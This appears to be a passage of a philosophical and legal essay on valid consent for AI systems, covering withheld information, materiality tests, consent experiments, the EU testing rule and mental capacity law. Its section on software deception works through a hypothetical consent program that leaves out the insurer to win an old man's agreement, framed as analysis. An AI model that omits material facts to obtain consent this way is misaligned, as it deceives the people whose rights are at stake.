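Sweeney's other condition for freely given permission is that the person gives it "while not having relevant information intentionally withheld". Whether someone who lacks relevant information meets this condition depends on why they lack it. Suppose a care company wants to put a listening device in an old man's bedroom so that it can call for help if he falls. He agrees without knowing a relevant fact about the recordings.

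| Why he doesn't know | Example | Freely given under Sweeney's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The company says the recordings stay in the house, but it sends them to his insurer | No, if telling someone a falsehood counts as withholding the truth |
| Deliberate silence | The company leaves out the insurer because it expects him to refuse | No |
| Negligent silence | The employee who wrote the request never thought of mentioning the insurer | Yes |
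| Ignorance on both sides | Years later, new software can detect illnesses from recordings like his, which nobody expected | Yes |

The condition should cover false statements as well as withheld information, because people can make false claims without knowing the truth. A sales agent who falsely says that the recordings stay in the house, without ever having checked, has no information to withhold. The same is true of a chatbot that makes up an answer.

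Sweeney's wording also doesn't specify who must withhold the information. If a supplier passes the recordings on and hides this from both the man and the company, the man's permission is invalid under that wording, even though the company has deceived nobody. The same difficulty arose with the father's threat in the kidney case.

A patient may tell her surgeon that she would rather not hear the risks of an operation. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need not discuss the risks with someone who makes this clear. Under Sweeney's condition, however, the patient could not validly agree to the operation until she had heard them. An exception for people who decline information would fix this.

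Negligent silence is a more serious gap, because a company that never asks its supplier where the recordings go has nothing to withhold. The court in *Montgomery* required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know about material risks, so forgetting to mention one can breach the duty. However, the breach is negligence, and the patient may still have consented. Lady Hale, one of the judges, quoted a textbook's view that the issue is whether the doctor gave enough information to avoid negligence, rather than to secure consent. A specification could likewise treat the permission as valid and record a separate wrong. That choice affects who owes compensation afterwards, but in either case a system that notices the omission should tell the man before it acts.

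### Which facts are relevant

The company can't tell him everything about the device, so a specification needs a test of which facts are relevant, or "material" in legal language. One option is to let the profession decide. Under the older English *Bolam* test, a doctor's conduct was acceptable if a responsible body of medical opinion supported it, and courts applied this to what doctors told patients as well as to treatment.

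*Montgomery* shows what was wrong with that. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk because she believed most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen. The court rejected *Bolam* for questions of disclosure because doctors can use medical expertise to judge how risky a birth is, but not to decide which risks a woman is willing to run. An AI company that defends a consent screen as standard in its industry is relying on the test that the court rejected.

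In its place, the court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second condition comes from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which a woman who was already blind in one eye anxiously asked about the risks of an operation, and nobody warned her that she might lose the sight of the other eye. The American case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which Sommers quotes in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), similarly requires physicians to tell patients about a treatment's inherent and potential hazards.

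A risk's probability alone doesn't determine whether it is material. *Montgomery* cites an appeal about a roughly 1% risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage. A judge in that appeal observed that a doctor might find that risk insubstantial, while the patient might find it serious enough to want to decide for herself. A rule that software must disclose every risk above a set probability would be easy to check, but it would miss unlikely risks that matter a great deal and include more likely ones that don't.

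Under a third test, associated with Dougherty, a fact is material if it is a deal-breaker, meaning that the person would have refused had she known it. This test does not refer to a reasonable person. The tests give different results when a person's reasons are unusual or private. In the table, the old man agrees to a lifting robot without knowing the fact in the first column.

| Undisclosed fact | Reasonable person only | *Montgomery* | Deal-breaker |
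|---|---|---|---|
| It films him at night. He would have agreed anyway | Material | Material | Not material |
| Its grips contain leather. He has told the company he is a strict vegan, and he would have refused | Not material | Material | Material |
| Its software comes from a firm he boycotts. He has told nobody, and he would have refused | Not material | Not material | Material |

The deal-breaker test follows the man's own will most closely, but the company can't apply it to the boycott unless he mentions the boycott. The *Montgomery* test depends only on what the receiver knows or should know. For an AI system with years of someone's messages, that may be far more than any doctor knows about a patient. The court also endorsed a warning from another Australian case against setting aside a patient's particular concerns just because she didn't ask certain questions.

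The Supreme Court used both tests in *Montgomery*. Materiality determined what the obstetrician should have said, but to win compensation, Mrs Montgomery also had to show that the information would have changed her decision. The lower courts, considering how she would have reacted to the small risk of a grave injury to the baby, had found that it wouldn't. The Supreme Court instead considered her reaction to a 9–10% risk of an emergency that was dangerous for her too, and concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean. Whether a missing fact is a deal-breaker can therefore depend on how one describes it.

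### Do trivial lies invalidate consent?

The philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum discuss a woman, Riya, who asks a man whether he is single and makes clear that she won't sleep with anyone who is cheating. He lies and says he is single, and they have sex. As Sommers reports their argument, Riya waived her rights against sex with a man who was not in a relationship, but this man was in one.

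The same reasoning seems to apply to anything a person cares about. If Riya would sleep only with graduates of a certain university, a man who slept with her after lying about his degree would also have done so without her valid consent. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld finds this absurd and concludes that the law should define rape by force rather than by lack of consent.

One reply, from Manson, narrows the test so that a lie invalidates consent if it concerns an extremely strong deal-breaker, such as who the partner is, but not if it concerns a weak one, such as his occupation. This fits many people's reactions, but someone has to decide how strong the deal-breaker must be, and a person may feel very strongly about something that others find silly. Dougherty instead accepts the consequence. He thinks it is up to each individual which features of a sexual encounter matter, and that a theory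 that overrides her judgment is mistaken about the purpose of sexual autonomy.

It helps to separate the question of whether consent is invalid from whether the deception should be punished. Sommers points out that scholars who agree that deceived sex is non-consensual still disagree about whether it should be a crime. She cites a 2007 count in which only seven American states treated every kind of fraud as invalidating consent to sex. The deal-breaker test also doesn't apply to most trivial lies, since few people would have refused if they had known someone's natural hair colour.

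The objection has less force for an AI system than for people on a date. The system will not go to prison for a small lie, and it can take back a false statement and ask again, as it can with a threat.

### What most people think

Philosophers and judges mostly assume that a serious lie invalidates consent. Sommers tested whether other people agree. She had American adults read short stories online in which someone lies about what he knows is a deal-breaker for another person, who then agrees. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank, who is married, tells her he isn't. Participants rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

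| Agreement to | Lie about | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Marital status | 100 | 77.2 |
| Ankle surgery | Whether insurance will pay | 97 | 66.6 |
| A police search | What the officers are looking for | 58 | 82.5 |
| Taking part in research | The purpose of the study | 51 | 72.6 |
| Buying a house | Termites | 48 | 73.3 |
| Sex | HIV status, with infection | 52 | 49.4 |

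Participants thought the lies were wrong. They rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness, but 32% of them still gave Ellen's consent the maximum score. When Sommers put five of the stories to a nationally representative sample of 252 people, most again thought there was consent in each story.

They might have meant only that the person said yes, which Westen calls factual consent. Sommers tested this with 111 people. Some read about a man who gets a woman to agree to sex by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. She says yes in that story too, but her average consent rating was 31.4, compared with 75.7 when the man lied about being married. Participants often commented that nobody had forced the deceived woman and that she had made her own choice.

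A further experiment had more mixed results. A surgeon fixes a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for another operation. In one version she has refused because her insurance won't pay. In the other she agrees because he lies about the insurance. Participants rated her consent at 7.7 on average after the refusal and 42.1 after the lie, which is still less than half the scale. When asked to vote as jurors, 69% of those who read about the refusal and 60% of those who read about the lie said the surgeon had committed battery, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants seem to have thought that the deceived patient partly consented.

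People also think some lies undermine consent more than others. When told of a man who poses as his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, people rated her consent at only 25.9 on average. To find out why, Sommers gave 604 people stories about a medical examination, a tattoo or a purchase. In one, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of students, and cares most about helping them learn. Participants saw more consent when the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything than when he said he would examine Brett's abdomen but examined his ears instead, even though they believed the lie about the students mattered more to Brett.

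So people seem to give more weight to whether the lie changes what the act is than to whether it would have changed the person's mind. Lawyers draw a similar line between "fraud in the factum", a lie about the act itself, and "fraud in the inducement", a lie about a reason for agreeing to it. This line is hard to apply because much depends on how one describes the act. For example, the police officers in the story did search Johnny's flat, as he had agreed, but they didn't search it for drugs. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) adds that researchers need a way to measure what is essential to an act without asking people about consent, or the explanation is circular.

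One reason for a specification to follow these judgments is that people will judge an AI system by their own idea of consent. Another is that it is easier to check whether a system did the described act than whether the act involved someone's private deal-breaker. But a standard based on the act overrides the priorities of the person whose rights are at stake. For example, it would let a surgeon lie about the bill. Sommers does not argue that the law should track public opinion.

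Suppose an AI system falsely tells a woman that her illness is incurable, and she asks it to help her die. If lies left consent valid, both the lie and the killing would stay on level 0 of Sweeney's two levels, and the system's owner could outweigh them by giving an order. That is reason enough for a lie about a known deal-breaker to invalidate permission, whatever most people think. The experiments are more useful as a warning that people who believe they consented despite a lie may never object, so a designer can't infer from their silence that they knew what they were agreeing to. But the stories all involved outright lies, so they don't show how people judge someone who merely says nothing.

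### When software deceives

Sweeney's condition turns on the word "intentionally", and it isn't obvious what software intends. In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that depends only on how agents behave. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of what affects what when several agents make choices. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ when S intentionally causes T to believe φ, φ is false, and S doesn't believe φ. In shorthand:

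Deceives(S, T, φ) = Intends_S(Believes_T(φ)) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬Believes_S(φ)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". T believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. Intention also has a behavioural test, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains in words. If the outcome an agent wanted were guaranteed anyway, the agent wouldn't mind switching to a different policy. Let π be the policy it chose, π′ an alternative, U its payoff and X the outcome. In simplified form, the agent chose π in order to bring about X if

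E[U | π′, with X guaranteed] ≥ E[U | π]

where E is the expected value. The paper illustrates this with a game in which S may be strong or weak and either defends or retreats. T sees only that choice and decides whether to attack. Since S is seldom weak, its best policy is always to defend, and T's is to attack only if S retreats. If T were certain not to attack, S would be content with the honest policy of retreating when weak. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack. A weak S that defends makes T act as though S were strong, which is false, so it deceives T. A strong S that makes the same move deceives nobody.

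The test also applies to requests for consent. Suppose the software for the listening device scores 10 points if the old man agrees and 0 if he refuses. He refuses if it mentions the insurer, so it leaves the insurer out and scores 10. If his agreement had been guaranteed, it would also have scored 10 by mentioning the insurer. The inequality holds, so the software left out the insurer to get his agreement. He acts as though the recordings stayed in the house, but the software's settings contain the insurer's address. This is deception, even if the man never thought about where the recordings go.

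If the scoring instead gives the software 1 point for any request under fifty words and nothing for the man's agreement, the software still leaves out the insurer, because mentioning it would take too many words. It would do the same if his agreement were guaranteed, so on this definition it hasn't deceived him. The man reads the same request under either scoring and can't tell which was used. An auditor could tell by looking at the scoring, or by running the software with agreement guaranteed and seeing what it discloses. If the company chose the second scoring because it knew what the software would leave out, then the company intended to withhold the information. A specification that covered only the software's intention would miss this.

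### Uses that nobody can foresee

The old man's recordings may later reveal illnesses that nobody could detect when he agreed. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that generative AI makes such problems pervasive. Consent is informed only if people can foresee roughly what they are permitting. A model trained on someone's data can produce endless outputs, in contexts that neither the person nor the developer can list in advance. People can therefore consent to the first use of their data, but they can't meaningfully consent to everything that may come of it.

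Their main example is a voice actor who records speech for a text-to-speech system and permits its use for audiobooks, but the trained model could also imitate her delivering hate speech or endorsing a politician. They add that companies can generate new information about people from what they already hold. The American retailer Target inferred which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was getting, and later learned that she was pregnant. Customers who let a shop record their purchases could hardly have expected it to infer a pregnancy from them.

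The argument is strongest against blanket permission. If the actor signs away "any use of my voice", she can't know what she is agreeing to, yet under Sweeney's wording her permission would still count, because nobody withheld anything. She understands the narrower permission for audiobooks well enough, and that consent remains valid even if a model makes her voice endorse a politician, which it doesn't cover. Consent also doesn't require foreseeing every result. *Montgomery* treats patients as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain and accept the risks. But patients usually know what kinds of harm to expect, and the actor who gives blanket permission doesn't.

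Someone still has to enforce a narrow permission after training, when the same model can produce both the audiobook and the hate speech. Pistilli and Trevelin note that an actors' union has made agreements with AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out, but that it is unclear how far these agreements protect them. According to Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, companies have also been quietly changing their terms of service so they can train AI models on more of their users' data. Neither the company nor its users knew about the new use when the users first agreed, but by the time the company changes its terms, it does know and is choosing not to tell them.

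That suggests a rule for the fourth kind of case. Permission given in shared ignorance can remain valid for what both sides understood, but once the receiver learns something material, it has to tell the giver before relying on the permission again. In *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* (2021), Hine similarly argues that a platform must inform users and try to put things right if its effects go beyond what anyone could reasonably have predicted. Pistilli's *Can AI Be Consentful?* (Hugging Face, 2025) proposes permissions that people revisit as a system gains abilities, along with collective decisions about some uses of data. Under such a rule, the company would have to go back to the old man before it screened his recordings for illness.

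### Telling people and making sure they understand

A company can disclose all the material facts to a person who doesn't understand them. *Principles into Practice*, guidance on military ethics and AI, lists information and understanding as separate conditions of informed consent in bioethics. It also separates understanding from capacity, which is the *ability* to understand. Sweeney's definitions cover withheld information and the person's state of mind but don't require understanding. A sane, sober woman who signs a full notice in a language she can't read would meet the conditions on both information and state of mind.

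Requiring full understanding would be too strict, though. Few patients understand everything on a consent form, yet most surely consent to their operations. Bromwich and Millum have argued that research participants need not understand everything that researchers must disclose to them. Their explanation of what is wrong with deception helps to show why. Deceiving someone about a matter that is his to decide interferes with his decision. The duty to disclose can be seen the same way, as a limit on how the person receiving consent may use her control over the information. If she presents it clearly and the patient skips half the page, she hasn't interfered with his decision.

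Still, the patient must understand roughly what will happen to him and that he can refuse, or he has not agreed to anything definite. *Montgomery* makes the doctor responsible for much of this. She must talk with the patient in terms he can follow, and the court said that bombarding him with technical information, or routinely demanding a signature, does not fulfil the duty.

Hine goes further and wants users to show that they understand how a platform's AI may affect them before they can use the platform. She suggests short lessons, like driver's education. She admits that the scale would be unprecedented, since Facebook alone had 2.7 billion monthly users in 2020, and that no single lesson would suit them all. A robot that asks one patient about one procedure can check understanding far more easily, by asking him to explain in his own words what it is about to do.

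Sometimes people don't know that an AI system is involved. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, in places where there may be no radiologist to check the result. In an early study, the software scored 0.84 at distinguishing people with tuberculosis from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Brown and Yamoah, the screening programmes don't tell patients that software has classified their X-rays or how often it is wrong, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. They also note that no systematic study has examined what patients in the region understand about such systems. This can happen without anyone deciding to hide the software, so Sweeney's condition may not apply. By the *Montgomery* test, a patient whom the software might wrongly send home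 would probably want to know about it.

### The EU's rule for testing AI on people

For trials of AI systems on people in real-world conditions, European lawmakers chose a fixed list of facts that participants must be told, rather than a general test. The rule is Article 61 of the AI Act and was Article 54b in the draft that member states' representatives endorsed in February 2024. In that draft, *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* (2024) requires participants to freely give informed consent before the test begins. It applies to tests outside regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings that authorities set up for trying new systems.

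Before they consent, participants must receive "concise, clear, relevant, and understandable" information about:

- the nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them;
- the conditions of the test, including how long they are likely to take part;
- their rights, including the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without detriment or having to give a reason;
- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions;
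- the test's identification number and whom to contact for more information.

Someone must also date and document the consent and give the participant a copy.

A machine could check most of this list, which is its main advantage over a test of materiality. The list also covers how to get a decision undone, which an ordinary medical consent form has little reason to include. But it mentions "possible inconvenience" and does not expressly mention error rates or the risk of harm, so a tester could go through every item and leave out the fact that mattered most to a participant. The information has to be understandable, but the article doesn't require anyone to check that the participant has understood it. The article also covers only testing, so it would give no such protection to a patient whose X-ray the finished product reads a year later.

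### Why longer notices don't help

Adding missing information to a notice doesn't always leave people better informed. Much American privacy regulation relies on notices that tell people what a company does with their data and leave them to manage their own choices. People who use many services get more notices than they could read, and each added paragraph makes the important information harder to find. A notice also can't list uses that nobody has thought of, and trying to cover them with a phrase like "to improve our services" makes the notice longer without telling the reader anything.

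*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* reports experiments about a seller who lies to a customer, who then signs a contract without reading the terms that contradict what he told her. Laypeople mistakenly thought that she had consented to the written terms and that they would be enforced, while people with legal training did not. Truthful fine print may therefore persuade a cheated customer that she has no grounds for complaint.

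*Forms of Commitment* (Sommers and Bohns, 2026) reports that laboratory participants who received a written request for an unrestricted search of their phones felt more pressure to agree than those who heard it aloud. In a second study, participants regarded written consent as more binding than spoken consent. A longer form may therefore make people feel more committed without making them better informed. Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* describes a related confusion, in which organisations tell people about a practice, let them opt out, and mistake this transparency for consent.

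A system that talks to people can do better than a notice because it can find out what matters to them. Before asking the old man to accept the listening device, it could ask whether anything would make him say no. If he replies that he doesn't want his insurer to hear him, the system can check this against its information about the recordings. He may not think of his insurer, so the system still has to mention the insurer, preferably in the first sentence.

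## Testing whether a person is in their right mind

A man wakes up delirious after an operation. He asks the nurse for soup, tells her the ward is a ship, and agrees that she may sell his car. Nobody has threatened him or withheld anything, so his permission is freely given under Sweeney's wording. The nurse still can't sell the car, because he isn't in control of the decision and might have said yes to anything she asked.

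DeGrazia and Millum, who write on bioethics, base the duty to get competent patients' consent on respect for autonomy, roughly a person's ability to run her life by her own values. When someone with that ability says yes, she decides what others may do to her. Someone who lacks that ability for a particular decision doesn't have this authority, however clearly she says yes, and another person may have to decide for her.

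If a system wrongly concludes that a woman can't make a decision, it takes away her control over her own body or money. If it wrongly concludes that she can, it may wrong her while believing that it has her permission. The system can withdraw a threat or correct a lie, but it can't cure delirium, however honestly it asks for consent.

### A list of states

Most of the detail in Sweeney's definition of the right mind comes from his list of examples, which ranges from breakups and lack of sleep to dementia and PTSD. He says only that people in these states *might* not be in their right mind. But "might" doesn't give a machine the yes-or-no answer it needs, so a designer could easily treat every state on the list as disqualifying.

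That would exclude many people. The World Health Organization estimates that 5.7% of the world's adults have depression, about 0.4% have schizophrenia, and 3.9% of people have had PTSD at some point in their lives. It also estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, which is about 1% of adults. If everyone with the other conditions also had depression, these four conditions would exclude about 6% of adults, or over 300 million people. If nobody had more than one of the conditions, they would exclude about 11%. These totals are rough, since the PTSD figure includes people who have recovered, and Sweeney may have had only severe depression in mind.

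Sleep deprivation makes the total much larger. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about a third of American adults sleep less than the recommended seven hours. If that counts as sleep-deprived, the list excludes about a third of adults for lack of sleep alone. On this reading, a tired man who tells his robot to switch off the lamp hasn't given "right mind" permission, so the robot violates his right to property by obeying him.

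A list has the advantage that software can look up a diagnosis, but a ten-year-old record of PTSD is little evidence of whether someone can decide today who may come into her kitchen. People would also have a reason to hide their diagnoses from any system that used them this way, and those who most needed care might be the best at hiding them. The items on the list work better as reasons to look more closely at a particular decision, but the system then needs some other test to apply.

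### The four abilities

The usual alternative is to test a person's abilities. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that American courts and doctors were already using to judge whether a patient could consent to treatment. The patient should be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options, and express a choice.

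Appreciation is easy to confuse with understanding. In Tennessee in 1978, Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman with gangrene in both feet, refused to let surgeons amputate them. She was lucid on most subjects and could follow a conversation about gangrene, but she believed her own feet were black from soot or dirt. A patient like her could understand that gangrene kills people without appreciating that it might kill her.

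Reasoning means comparing the options by their consequences and reaching a conclusion that fits what one has said about them. A patient who says she wants above all to avoid surgery, then chooses surgery but can't say why, may have trouble reasoning. To express a choice, she must be able to communicate it in some way and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague later developed the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview that assesses these abilities. It takes about 15 to 20 minutes. The clinician describes the patient's disorder and the proposed treatment, asks her to explain them in her own words, and then asks what she thinks about them and how she is choosing.

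| Ability | What the interviewer asks about | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The disorder, the treatment, its benefits and risks | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Whether she accepts that she has the disorder and that treatment might help her | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | How she compares options, what consequences she foresees, whether her choice follows | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | Whether she can state one | 0–2 |

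The interview has no pass mark, so the clinician has to judge whether the scores are good enough for the particular decision. Clinicians don't add the four scores together, because a patient who believed her gangrene was dirt could then make up for it by listing side effects well. The interview therefore doesn't give an AI system a single number to check, though a system could still use the questions.

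How much the patient has to understand is disputed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires only that she know that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what the request is for. By that standard, someone who could never follow a discussion of survival rates might still validly agree to an operation. A MacCAT-T interviewer, by contrast, would expect her to explain the benefits and risks.

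### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision for himself under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* if he lacks any one of four abilities. These partly match Appelbaum and Grisso's four.

| Appelbaum and Grisso | Mental Capacity Act |
|---|---|
| Understand | Understand the information relevant to the decision |
| No separate ability | Retain it, if only for a short period |
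| Appreciate | No separate ability; courts usually deal with it under understanding or weighing |
| Reason | Use or weigh the information in making the decision |
| Express a choice | Communicate the decision by any means |

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. A person counts as able to understand this information if they could understand it when explained in simple language or with pictures. A woman with poor memory may have had capacity when she agreed to something in the morning, even if she forgets it by the evening.

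Under section 2, the inability must also exist "at the material time" and result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. Coventry City Council's explanation of the Act includes illness, disability, and the effects of drugs and alcohol. The Act doesn't cover a man who has no impairment but whose domineering brother makes all his decisions. His case is closer to the cases about pressure.

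*Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the official commentary on the Act, explains that a person may lack capacity for one matter but have it for another, or have it one day and not the next. A military ethics guide, *What does "informed consent" mean?*, gives the example of a child or someone in cognitive decline who might be able to consent to a vaccination but not to complex surgery. A database field that marks a person as "lacks capacity" should therefore also record the decision and time to which the label applies.

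Anyone applying the test must follow three principles in section 1. They must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that he doesn't. They may not treat him as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help him and failed. Nor may they treat him as unable merely because his decision is unwise. The commentary on these principles suggests helping people by finding them a comfortable environment or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. A care robot could, for example, turn off the television and ask again after breakfast.

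The Act also rules out using Sweeney's list as the test. Nobody can establish a lack of capacity "merely by reference to" a person's age, appearance or condition, or to behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. In legal proceedings the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so a court that thinks there is a 40% chance that a woman lacks capacity must treat her as having it.

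The wording of the test in section 3 was in force in August 2026, but the official guidance on it is old. The main Code of Practice dates from 2007, and the government consulted on a new draft in 2022 but didn't take it forward, according to *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. The Code's order of questions is outdated. It tells assessors to look for an impairment first, whereas in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) the Supreme Court began with whether the person can make the decision and then turned to the cause. Starting with the diagnosis makes it easier to assume that someone can't decide because she has schizophrenia. According to *Update on LPS and revised Code*, the government promised in October 2025 to consult in the first half of 2026 and use the responses for a final Code. The government hasn't made clear what that Code will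 cover or when it will appear.

The Isle of Man is adopting similar rules. Its Capacity Act 2023, which also concerns a person's capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time, comes into force in stages from April 2027, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Draft Code of Practice sets out rights and protections* (2026).

### One person, two decisions

The two kinds of test give very different results for someone like Ruth, a hypothetical woman with depression. She has a household robot and a software agent that handles her money and paperwork. On Tuesday the robot asks whether it may clean her bedroom, and she says yes. On Wednesday she tells the agent to start transferring her flat to her brother, saying she will never get better and doesn't deserve a home.

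| Test | Cleaning the bedroom | Giving away the flat |
|---|---|---|
| The list, read literally | No valid permission | No valid permission |
| Understand and retain | Yes | Yes. She can explain that the flat would be his and she would have to leave |
| Appreciate | Yes | Doubtful. Her doctor expects her to recover, but she is certain that she can't |
| Reason, or use and weigh | Yes | Doubtful. Where she would live plays no part in her thinking |
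| Express a choice | Yes | Yes |

The list gives the same answer both times, and that answer is wrong about the bedroom. It may well be right on Wednesday, but for a poor reason. To see why, suppose Ruth arranged the transfer with a solicitor before she became ill, because her brother's family has nowhere to live and she is moving in with her partner. Her diagnosis and the flat are the same, but she now passes the test for every ability, and her permission looks valid.

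The abilities are harder to check than the items on the list. To tell the two versions apart, the agent has to find out why Ruth wants to give the flat away, and she may not want to tell it. The law doesn't require her to justify her decisions to everyone she deals with. The agent could reasonably ask about her flat, but not interview her about her bedroom.

### Having an ability and using it

The word "rational" in Sweeney's definition could mean that a person is able to decide rationally, or that she made this decision rationally. Most people have the ability but often don't use it. A man might be able to weigh the risks of an operation but agree to it on impulse because he likes the surgeon.

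Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested which of these matters to ordinary people. They point out that many philosophers and bioethicists want the decision itself to be rational, or to reflect the person's own values. In their first experiment, 364 American online participants (after exclusions) each read one story in which a man says yes to ankle surgery, to sex after a date, or to a police search of his home. In one version he can weigh the pros and cons and does so, in another he can but doesn't, and in a third he can't. Participants rated statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent", and the researchers used the ratings to calculate a consent score between 1 and 7.

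The second experiment, with 384 people, used failures that were easier to picture. Marvin agrees to the surgery on an impulse, under peer pressure, without informing himself, or out of superstition. Participants also read that surgery is the wrong choice for him and that he would have refused if he had thought about it properly.

| Average consent score | Able, and used the ability | Able, but didn't use it | Unable |
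|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: surgery, sex, police search | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Study 2: four kinds of bad decision | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Study 3: selling a bracelet | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two studies, people considered careless consent no less valid than careful consent. They did notice the carelessness, since in the first study they thought the careless man was less likely than the careful one to have made the right choice (4.19 versus 5.05).

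The third study tested whether these judgments affect people's rights. Jessica is in hospital, and Sam asks if he may sell her diamond bracelet. He wants the money and suspects she will regret agreeing. She says yes, and Melanie, who knows nothing of this, buys the bracelet online. When Jessica had thought it through, 81% of participants said the bracelet now belonged to Melanie. When she was lucid but hadn't thought about it at all, 57% did, and when heavy medication had left her unable to think, only 21% did. Participants judged Sam much more harshly when Jessica was lucid but hadn't thought about it than when she had, even though most still said the bracelet was Melanie's.

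Here carelessness did reduce the consent score. The woman in the story was recovering in hospital and was described as thinking clearly, but Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that some participants didn't believe this, and the ratings of her abilities support their suspicion. So people may treat a rash decision as evidence that someone lacks the ability to decide, which is reasonable as long as it isn't the only evidence.

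These results have some weaknesses. Only 153 of the 303 people in the third study passed its checks. In the second, the evidence that carelessness makes *no* difference was weak. When Marvin was able to inform himself but didn't, his score seemed closer to the score he got when he was unable to than to the one he got when he was careful. And in the first two studies, even the man who was unable to decide scored above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants thought his consent was worse but on average didn't reject it.

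Still, the pattern fits the English rule about unwise decisions and Renzo's claim that a refusal made on a whim is still a refusal. It may also help explain why people in Sommers's earlier experiments thought that deceived people had consented, since a lie leaves the victim's *ability* to decide intact. When a machine applies it, a rule about ability is much less intrusive than a rule that each decision must be rational. Under the second rule, the system would have to grade everything its user permitted, and it could overrule her whenever it rated her reasoning as poor.

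### Whether higher stakes demand more ability

Ruth's two decisions differ in difficulty and in how much she could lose. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the possible loss matters too, because judging competence means balancing a patient's well-being against her right to decide for herself. On their view, the more harm would follow from accepting her choice rather than an alternative, the more ability she needs for that choice to stand. Philosophers call this a sliding scale.

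Requiring more mental ability for riskier choices has a strange consequence. A woman might have a serious infection that antibiotics would almost certainly cure. Accepting them is safe, so she needs little ability to accept, but she might die if she refuses, so she needs a lot to refuse. If her ability is somewhere in between, she is competent to say yes but not to say no, even though she has the same information and the same mind in either case.

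Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that this confuses danger with difficulty. A decision may require more ability because it is more complicated, but a dangerous decision can be very simple. He thought the danger instead justifies more care in finding out whether the person meets the standard. In his reply, Brock accepted the asymmetry because he thought the purpose of judging competence is to decide whether to respect a particular choice.

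Made-up numbers show how the two views differ. Suppose the infection decision requires an ability of 5 out of 10, and the system estimates the woman's ability at 6, give or take 2. On the sliding scale, refusing might require 8, so she probably fails however well the system measures her ability. If the stakes affect only how much evidence is needed, the requirement stays at 5. The system isn't yet sure that she meets it, so it should ask more questions or get a second opinion, which may well show that she is able to refuse.

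Wicclair's version seems better for machines. On the sliding scale, whoever estimates the harm has much influence over whose refusals count, and a doctor who thinks a refusal foolish can keep raising the standard until the patient fails to meet it. A company that sells treatment robots would be tempted to do the same, and almost everyone would count as competent to accept treatment. But Wicclair's version requires gathering more evidence, which takes time that someone with a fast-moving infection may not have.

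### Values that come from an illness

A person can pass all four tests and still seem not to be deciding for herself. In the early 2000s Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia nervosa, using the MacCAT-T along with longer conversations. The participants mostly did very well on the formal test. They understood the disorder and could reason about treatment, but some said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive.

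If that is what a patient values, her refusal to eat follows logically. Many people nonetheless feel that the refusal comes from the illness rather than from her. In philosophical terms, the decision lacks authenticity, which Demaree-Cotton and Sommers describe as being guided by values and desires "that are truly one's own". In 1997, the philosopher Carl Elliott raised a similar worry about severe depression. A depressed person may understand exactly how risky an experiment is and not care what happens to her, and Elliott doubted that researchers should accept consent given in that state.

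Nobody has a reliable way to tell which values are a person's own. Doctors can't judge by how long she has held them, because a woman who converts to a religion at forty and then refuses blood transfusions has new values that are surely hers. They can't judge by whether the values harm her either, because mountaineers risk their lives for values that are their own. Doctors could ask whether she would endorse the value after recovering, but some people never recover, and a recovered patient may disown beliefs she sincerely held. Some patients with anorexia also regard the illness as part of who they are.

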